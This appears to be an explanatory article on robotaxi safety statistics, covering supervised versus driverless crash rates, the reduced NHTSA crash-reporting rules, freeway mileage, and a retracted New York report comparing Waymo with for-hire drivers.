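The IIHS data include 53 incidents involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Teoh and colleagues considered 10 of them police-reportable and thought the Zoox vehicle was the main contributor in one of those 10. They classified none of the 10 as driverless.

A supervised car's crash rate measures the car and its supervisor together. A supervisor who brakes in time might prevent a crash that the car would have had on its own, so supervision could make the automation look safer than it is. Supervised crash rates can also make it look less safe, because companies often use supervisors when they test new software or drive on unfamiliar streets.

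The IIHS data weakly suggest that supervising drivers prevent some crashes. Across all companies, the automated car was the striking vehicle in four of 53 reportable crashes with a supervising driver on board (8%), compared with 17 of 105 driverless ones (16%). The numbers are too small to rule out chance, and the two groups also differ in companies and streets.

The same problem applies to Tesla, whose data Archer expected to follow Waymo's. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, six months after the IIHS data end, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Crashes on rides with a monitor cannot count toward a driverless crash rate, even if Tesla publishes the mileage. A fair comparison with Waymo in Phoenix would need Tesla's unsupervised miles there, the crashes on those miles, and the same threshold for counting a crash.

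A small fleet would also need time to build up a useful record. Waymo's early rates in Phoenix were erratic. Its cars had one reportable crash over 328,000 miles in 2021, a rate of 3.05 per million miles, and none over 454,000 miles in 2022. By 2024, with 20.9 million miles, the rate was 0.96. Because of that single crash, a comparison with a large, established fleet in 2021 could have made Waymo look three times as dangerous.

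### What companies no longer have to report

Since June 16, 2025, the Standing General Order has required fewer reports of minor crashes. A company must still report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, inflates an airbag, leads to a tow or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. The company must now report other crashes with property damage only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the robotaxi struck another vehicle or object. Those reports are due by the middle of the following month.

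The table applies the old and new rules to five invented crashes, none of which leads to a tow.

| Crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Another car bumps the robotaxi and causes $600 in damage | Report | No report |
| The robotaxi bumps another car and causes $600 in damage | Report | Report |
| The robotaxi scrapes a pole and causes $600 in damage | Report | Report |
| Another car bumps the robotaxi, causes $600 in damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck but no hospital visit | Report | No report |
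| The robotaxi hits a cyclist | Report within one day | Report within five days |

In *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley used a case like the first one to show that some crashes no longer need to be reported.

Reports per mile could therefore fall after June 2025 even if robotaxis drove no better. In 528 of the 736 incidents in the IIHS sample (72%), the automated car was not the striking vehicle and a police report was unlikely. Many such incidents would no longer need a report, but others still would because a robotaxi's sensors are expensive to repair.

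The remaining reports could also make robotaxis look more aggressive. Suppose a fleet is hit in 90 minor crashes and hits something in 10. If 60 of the 90 are no longer reported, the share of reported crashes in which the robotaxi hit something rises from 10% to 25%, even though the same crashes occurred.

Waymo finds its injury crashes in the reports it files under the order. Unless it adds cases like the fourth crash in the table from its own records, its injury rate since June 2025 will be slightly too low. The effect is probably small, and it doesn't affect the counts of airbag deployments and serious injuries. But it would favor cities where a larger share of the mileage is recent. About half of Austin's miles up to June 2026 came in the first six months of that year, compared with a quarter of Phoenix's. Austin's lead over Phoenix for injury crashes depends on a single crash, so even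 a small effect could explain it.

### Reforms so far and the data IIHS wants

NHTSA has asked for permission to keep collecting the reports for another three years. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting under the simpler rules, down from 31,319. It dropped the one-day deadline partly because its staff often did not follow up on a report for several days. The changes it describes reduce or simplify the reports but do not add mileage data. The order requiring the reports runs from April 2025 to April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

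Other federal changes were still at the planning stage in 2026. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA plans to seek public comment on how to assess automated driving, according to the regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website. It expects this to lead to repeatable tests of driving skills and to metrics for predicting and tracking safety outcomes. Using an outcome metric to compare companies or cities would also require mileage data.

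Teoh and colleagues have more specific requests for the federal crash data. Besides mileage from every company, the injury scale that police databases use and one main record per crash, they want:

- separate mileage for driverless and supervised operation
- a record of whether a human or the automation was driving immediately before the impact, instead of at any time in the previous 30 seconds
- a clear distinction between remote staff who control a car and those who only assist it
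- standard codes for common damage, such as a scratched bumper, broken glass or a damaged sensor
- the same crash types as in national databases of human crashes
- a shared number for all the robotaxis involved in one crash
- a ban on redacting a crash narrative completely

The 2025 amendment still lets companies ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential. Mileage is the most important data requested, because it would let researchers calculate a crash rate for any company, even if they still had to read the narratives to decide which crashes to count.

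### Freeways

The IIHS and Waymo comparisons both leave out freeways, which carry more than a third of passenger-vehicle miles in Maricopa County. Claims based on these comparisons about which city is safest for robotaxis therefore don't cover freeway driving.

KJZZ reported that Waymo was gradually restoring freeway trips in Phoenix by late July, after the construction-zone recall, with more cities to follow. Focal News later reported that the company had suspended freeway rides in November.

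Results from surface streets don't necessarily apply to freeways. Cars on a freeway meet no cross traffic and few pedestrians, so some of the crashes that Waymo avoids best on city streets are rare there. Freeway crashes also happen at higher speeds. A robotaxi that stops because its software can't handle a situation may only be a nuisance on a 25 mph street, but it could cause a serious crash on a freeway.

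Freeway miles would also distort the ranking of cities if Waymo combined them with miles on other roads. In the four urban areas of the IIHS study, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. If the share in Phoenix is similar, and 37% of the miles there are driven on freeways, human drivers in Phoenix crash about half as often per mile on freeways as on other roads.

Waymo's cars in Phoenix have a crash rate of 1.10 per million miles on surface streets in the IIHS data. If they followed the same pattern, with 37% of their driving on freeways and half the crash rate there, their overall rate would fall to about 0.90 without any improvement in their driving. That drop is three times the difference between Phoenix and Los Angeles in the IIHS paper. A city where Waymo restored freeway trips early would gain an advantage in overall crash rate over cities where it restored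 them later.

A separate crash rate for freeways would solve this problem. Waymo's researchers have already calculated human benchmarks for freeways, so a comparison would still need Waymo's freeway miles and crashes for each city. A reliable result would require many miles, because crashes are rarer on freeways and the most serious ones are rarer still.

### A retracted comparison in New York

A comparison can easily go wrong when the robotaxis and the human drivers are in different cities, as happened in New York. On July 20, 2026, the advocacy group Open Plans and a Hunter College transportation research program founded by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner, published a report on how robotaxis would affect the city. Open Plans announced in its press release, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was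 one and a half times that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts.

The researchers reasonably chose these professional drivers as the benchmark because robotaxis would mostly replace them. They compared Waymo's nationwide record since 2020 with city data on the for-hire fleet. City Journal reported that they used the following figures.

| | Waymo, nationwide | New York for-hire vehicles |
|---|---|---|
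| Miles | 220 million | 1.75 billion |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 2.15 |
| Crashes with a death or serious injury | 3 | 16 |
| Rate of these per million miles | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.003 to 0.040 | 0.005 to 0.015 |

*The researchers have since retracted the comparison of serious crashes.*

Even in this version, Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile. For serious crashes, the two intervals overlap so much that Waymo's true rate could be either lower or higher. The researchers acknowledged in the report that "the data cannot rule out Waymo having a comparable KSI rate", where KSI stands for killed or seriously injured.

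One of Waymo's three crashes also had nothing to do with how its car drove. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes a human driver in San Francisco who hit a line of stopped cars at 98 mph, pushing one of them into an empty Waymo waiting at a red light. A crash count should include this crash because the human benchmark includes crashes regardless of fault, but with only three crashes, it makes up a third of the total.

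The worst error was using two different definitions of a serious injury. According to City Journal, the figure for the for-hire fleet included only "critical" injuries, which threaten life or are likely to cause long-term disability. The figure for all New York traffic used a much broader definition that included fractures and concussions. As a result, the for-hire fleet was counted as having 16 crashes with a death or serious injury, 15 of them fatal, while the city as a whole had about 13 such crashes for every fatal one. It is implausible that for-hire drivers hardly ever seriously injured anyone without killing someone.

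City Journal estimated the missing crashes by applying the citywide ratio to the for-hire fleet:

15 fatal crashes × (3,188 ÷ 252) = about 190 crashes with a death or serious injury

That gives a rate of 0.11 per million miles, about eight times Waymo's. The article is an opinion piece in favor of robotaxis, and for-hire drivers may have a different mix of crashes from other drivers. But the researchers' own correction gave almost the same result.

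The safety analysis was retracted within weeks, after Waymo pointed out flaws. The stated reason was discrepancies in the city's data and definitions for serious crashes, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). In the revised report, Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the for-hire fleet and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). The for-hire fleet's rate of these serious crashes was therefore nearly eight times Waymo's.

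The correction also undermines the original claim that for-hire drivers are 14 times safer than the average New York driver, because changing 16 serious crashes to 190 would remove nearly all of that advantage. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's preliminary safety record "encouraging" but still describes for-hire drivers as safer than everyday drivers. According to City Journal, the original data showed for-hire drivers doing slightly worse than average drivers on injury crashes.

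Schwartz told Nessen that the second look was "not as bad as we made it sound, but there's still problems". He expects robotaxis to eventually become clearly safer than professional drivers. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety science, called the weeks before the correction counterproductive but was glad the researchers made the correction.

### Does a record travel?

Even the corrected figures compare Waymo's cars in Phoenix, San Francisco and elsewhere with professional drivers in New York. In April, an op-ed in Streetsblog NYC (2026) argued that the industry's results in cities such as Phoenix reveal "very little" about how robotaxis would fare in New York. Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher made a similar point against the July report, warning "against comparisons that extrapolate Waymo's safety performance from one place to another". He said the company could not be certain what its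 safety benefit in New York would be.

Both are right to be cautious, but "very little" is too strong. Waymo's injury crash rate through June 2026 ranged only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across five quite different cities. If its New York rate fell within that range, it would be 60% to 76% below the for-hire rate of 2.15. This is a reasonable first guess, though the rate could fall outside the range because New York has more pedestrians and regular snow.

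New York has provided almost no evidence on robotaxi crash rates. Waymo tested eight cars there with a driver behind the wheel and no passengers, and its permit expired in March 2026. Those cars had no reported crashes, but results from such a small, supervised fleet are not useful for judging a driverless service.

Cities also differ in how far robotaxis drive empty. The retraction did not cover the New York report's figures on this. Waymo's cars in California drove 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, 14.8% more than the 1.49 miles driven by New York's Ubers and Lyfts. Streetsblog NYC (2026) described this as a 14.8% higher rate of empty driving, but the empty miles alone were 45% higher, at 0.71 compared with 0.49.

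The extra driving would reduce Waymo's safety benefit. With 62% fewer injury crashes per mile but 14.8% more miles, Waymo would still have 56% fewer injury crashes per passenger mile. In California, its cars spend about 58% of their waiting time parked, and the researchers estimated that reducing this to 33% would raise empty mileage by 37%. The reduction in injury crashes per passenger mile would then shrink to about 50%. Waymo says its empty mileage in California is falling. City Journal adds that yellow taxis drive more empty miles than Waymo's cars, so replacing those taxis could reduce traffic.

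Researchers can test fairly soon whether Waymo also crashes less often than human drivers in a new city. At the average rates in the IIHS study, 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, about 3 million driverless miles would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Determining whether Waymo crashes more or less often there than in Phoenix would usually take far longer.

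The test would apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Kidd told KJZZ that robotaxis have so far operated mostly in ideal conditions, on sunny days and well-marked roads. Two of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. Without data on mileage by weather, that could mean either that the cars drive well in the rain or that they have rarely driven in it.
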